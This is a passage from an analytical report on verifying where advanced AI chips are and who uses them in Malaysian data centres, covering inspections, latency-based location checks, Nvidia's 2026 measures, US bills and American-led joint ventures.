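Software can also identify what kind of work the chips are doing from power use, network traffic and similar signals. Ansari cites a classifier that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against operators who disguise their work.

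The chips themselves could count their operations. H100s already contain counters for this, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware may be able to tamper with them. A tamper-resistant version need not take up much of the chip. One design that Ansari describes spreads 10,000 small security blocks over it, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. On an H100, with its 80 billion transistors, they would take up at most

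10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%.

The main obstacle is that no working prototype of the counter exists. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the chips into use. If the chip companies started today, that would be between 2032 and 2034, by which time the example venture's H100s would have been scrapped. Even a perfect counter would record only how much work a chip did, so it couldn't show who the work was for.

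### Inspections

Physical inspection works well against diversion, and inspectors don't need to examine every server. Suppose someone has sent 125 of the venture's 500 servers to China and put empty cases in their place. If inspectors pick ten servers at random and test whether each contains working GPUs, the chance that they find at least one fake is about

1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 94%.

If only five servers were missing, the chance would fall to about 10%. Just counting boxes would find nothing in either case. The inspectors should also verify the GPUs' identities, since prosecutors allege that Supermicro's co-founder and others used fake equipment to pass audits.

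Serial numbers help when a server turns up in the wrong place. Gigabyte has confirmed that the servers Bloomberg traced to a Shanghai data centre had first gone to an unnamed Malaysian customer, according to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. A check at that customer's site after the servers left would presumably have shown that they were missing.

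High prices in China create a strong temptation to move chips there. A B300 system that costs about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. At those prices, a dealer would make about $2.2 million on each system before paying smugglers and middlemen.

### How location checks work

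A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a version in which "landmark servers" at known places send the messages. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, so another chip can't answer for it. Researchers have demonstrated the method with H100s.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and they have to go there and back, so

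maximum distance = 200 km × time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

Suppose the example venture's data centre is in Johor and the landmark is in Singapore. If the chip answers within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres from the landmark. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip has moved, because busy networks also cause delays. The verifier would therefore repeat the test and look at the fastest answers.

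A smuggler could also exploit delays by leaving a small device in Johor that forwards the verifier's messages to a chip in China. If response times vary a lot even without forwarding, the verifier has to accept slow answers, and each extra millisecond it allows means the chip could be about 100 kilometres farther away. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, propose putting a 5G radio inside the GPU's package, so that the answer never passes through software the operator controls. In their simulations, response times without forwarding varied by only 2.6 milliseconds, and the system rejected every answer forwarded from 300 kilometres away. With ordinary 5G, it rejected every forwarded answer only when the chip was at least 2,000 kilometres away.

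These results come from simulations with a single device and no other traffic. The design would need new chips and a private 5G cell at every data centre, with each cell run by someone other than the chips' owner. For a venture in Malaysia, the simpler landmark method may be good enough because China is far away. A well-connected data centre should usually respond to a nearby landmark in much less than 26 milliseconds.

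The 5G design also stops a chip that fails the check. Each successful answer earns a short "lease" to keep computing, and the chip halts when the lease runs out. Rajaraman and colleagues set the time limit so that an honest chip fails about one check in a thousand. For the example venture that means

4,000 chips × 0.001 = 4 failures per round of checks.

If each lease lasted only until the next check, about four GPUs would always be paused, which could hold up a training run that needs all of them at once. Longer leases would largely solve this, but would also let a stolen chip run longer. Nvidia opposes all shutdown features, arguing that hackers could use them too. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quotes the company as saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". This is a reasonable objection to remote shutdown, but a much weaker one to a check that only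 reports a chip's location.

No version of the check reveals a remote user. The landmark measures the distance to the chip, which stays the same when someone in Beijing sends work to Johor. If the Chinese partner secretly used 1,000 of the venture's 4,000 GPUs, all 4,000 would still respond on time from the right place.

### Nvidia's measures in 2026

Nvidia has tightened its own checks by introducing a whitelist that more than halved the number of authorised buyers in Asia. According to Tom's Hardware, which draws on the Financial Times, this encouraged more Chinese groups to lease computing power. That is unsurprising, because a whitelist controls who buys the chips, not who uses them. A joint venture with a respectable Malaysian majority owner might well qualify for the whitelist.

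Nvidia has also reportedly instructed cloud partners in every country to keep Chinese firms to a minority of their business, with 51% or more going to other customers. Its sales and regional teams gave the instruction verbally, and it applies only to new deals. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied it. An unwritten rule is hard for outsiders to audit, and it isn't clear whether partners should measure revenue, GPU-hours or something else. A Chinese firm's front company with a Malaysian name would count towards the 51%, so the rule gives data centres a reason to accept one. The rule could still limit openly Chinese business. One Singapore-based group said it was difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the United States.

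The third measure is Fleet Intelligence, software that reports the identity and location of GPUs. Nvidia first required it for Southeast Asian companies that wanted to become its cloud partners. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced it would require the software for all neoclouds outside the United States, so that customers can show BIS where their chips are. So far it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, fewer than the 136,000 units that Megaspeed alone imported.

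Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the operator installs such software and can disable or remove it. In the example venture, the operator may be the Chinese partner. If 1,000 GPUs stopped reporting, Nvidia would at least have a reason to send an inspector. Nvidia says it will continue to check customers' sites after delivery, but it has not disclosed what happens to a customer that doesn't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

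Nvidia could also tell governments more about its customers. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged it to disclose which companies buy its GPUs. Malaysia requires no import permits for these chips, so a list of deliveries would let officials check what they find in the data centres, mainly to detect chips that have been diverted.

### The bills in Congress

Four bills would change how the US monitors chips abroad or their use. None was law on 5 December 2026.

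| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad, and reports of suspected diversion | Leaders agreed to include it in the annual defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress more say over export rules, and restrict Chinese remote use | Leaders agreed to include it in the annual defence bill |
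| Remote Access Security Act | Give the Commerce Department clear power over remote use | Passed the House in January 2026, stalled in the Senate |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Reward people who report illegal exports | Passed the Senate in May 2026 and went to the House |

The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). Both it and the AI Overwatch Act now have a good chance of becoming law. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach them to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Attached bills can still drop out at this stage. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed. This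 time the White House has signalled support for some of the chip measures (Mint, *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks*) and wrote provisions on overseas data centres into the AI Overwatch Act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

For joint ventures, those provisions matter more than the tracking requirement. The Chip Security Act would help find servers that had left Malaysia. The AI Overwatch Act could cover a Chinese partner that used servers still in Malaysia, and might also settle some of the doubt about whether BIS had the power to issue its November rule. Nvidia now supports a law that would authorise the rule. In July it was still warning that the Remote Access Security Act could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI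 chips*.

The whistleblower bill has had less attention but may suit joint ventures best, because many people in a venture could know about redirection. People whose information led to a successful case would receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, according to Mangalorean.com's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. If BIS valued the redirection of 1,000 GPUs at their purchase price of $40 million, the maximum fine would be $80 million and the reward would be $8 million to $24 million, a large sum for an engineer in Johor. But BIS would first have to collect the fine from a foreign company, and the bill's protection against dismissal might not bind a Malaysian employer.

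### Ventures led by American companies

A joint venture can also be a safeguard if an American partner runs the servers. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, has proposed such ventures in the Gulf, led by US companies. Gulf states have money and energy for data centres, and US courts and investigators could reach the American partner.

The closest existing example is G42, the Emirati AI company that sold its Chinese holdings under American pressure. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in return for a minority stake and a board seat. G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud, and the two companies gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments in a binding agreement. Microsoft's influence comes from its money, its board seat and the technology G42 depends on, much like the Chinese partner's influence in the example venture.

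The case is good evidence that access to American chips can persuade a company to change its investments, but weaker evidence that such a partnership prevents redirection. Selling shares in ByteDance removes a known tie to China, but it doesn't show who uses G42's GPUs, and most of the agreement's terms are private. The UAE's better treatment since then doesn't settle the question either. When BIS announced in July 2026 that it would ease export controls for the country, it cited the UAE's status as a defence partner and its support for US security interests, not the success of any checks on data centres.

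An American majority stake would not be a sufficient check. AMD owned 51% of one of its Chinese ventures but could not direct the business. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule exempts buyers with an American ultimate parent from the new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. This creates a similar risk, because an American firm could hold 51% of a venture there and let a Chinese partner with 49% run the servers. The venture could import its chips without a licence and might look safer than it was, although the limit on Chinese use would still apply.

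American companies also have commercial reasons to serve Chinese customers, as Oracle's cancelled deal with Tencent shows. An American operator is easier to investigate and has more to lose, but somebody still has to check its customers. The host government would still control the land, the electricity and, in a serious dispute, the building that houses the chips.

### Privacy, sovereignty and the risk of losing buyers

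Detailed usage reports could reveal when a company is training a new model and how much it is spending. Malaysian customers might not want a foreign government or a rival to know this. An independent auditor could see the full records and send BIS only the total for each group of customers, along with any discrepancies. This would protect honest customers fairly well, though they would have to trust the auditor.

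Sovereignty is a harder problem, because a compulsory tracker would give the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) information about computers in Malaysia, and a lease system might let the agency turn them off. Malaysia could reasonably refuse to run a hospital or a ministry on such machines. But its government also wants to know who buys the chips and whether they leave the country. It would probably accept location reports and joint inspections more readily if it received the same information as BIS.

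Strict checks may also drive customers to other suppliers. This risk seems limited for now, because China has too few chips of its own. Tom's Hardware puts the supply of Chinese-designed chips at up to 3.5 million in 2026, against demand of well over 5 million, so there can't be many to spare for data centres in Malaysia. The risk will grow as China produces more chips.

Customers can also move to another country. After the White House said that Moonshot had used Blackwell chips at a site in Thailand, the company discussed renting at least 8,000 of them in Europe. Checks that applied only to Southeast Asia would therefore miss part of the demand, which favors worldwide requirements like Nvidia's.

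Fear of new rules can even give Chinese customers more of the control over providers that the checks are meant to expose. Tom's Hardware cites a CNBC source who described a proposal that Moonshot pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. The larger payment protects a provider that may suddenly have to cut the customer off. But the more a Chinese customer pays in advance, the more the provider owes it, and the more an ordinary rental resembles the arrangement between Megaspeed and Alibaba.
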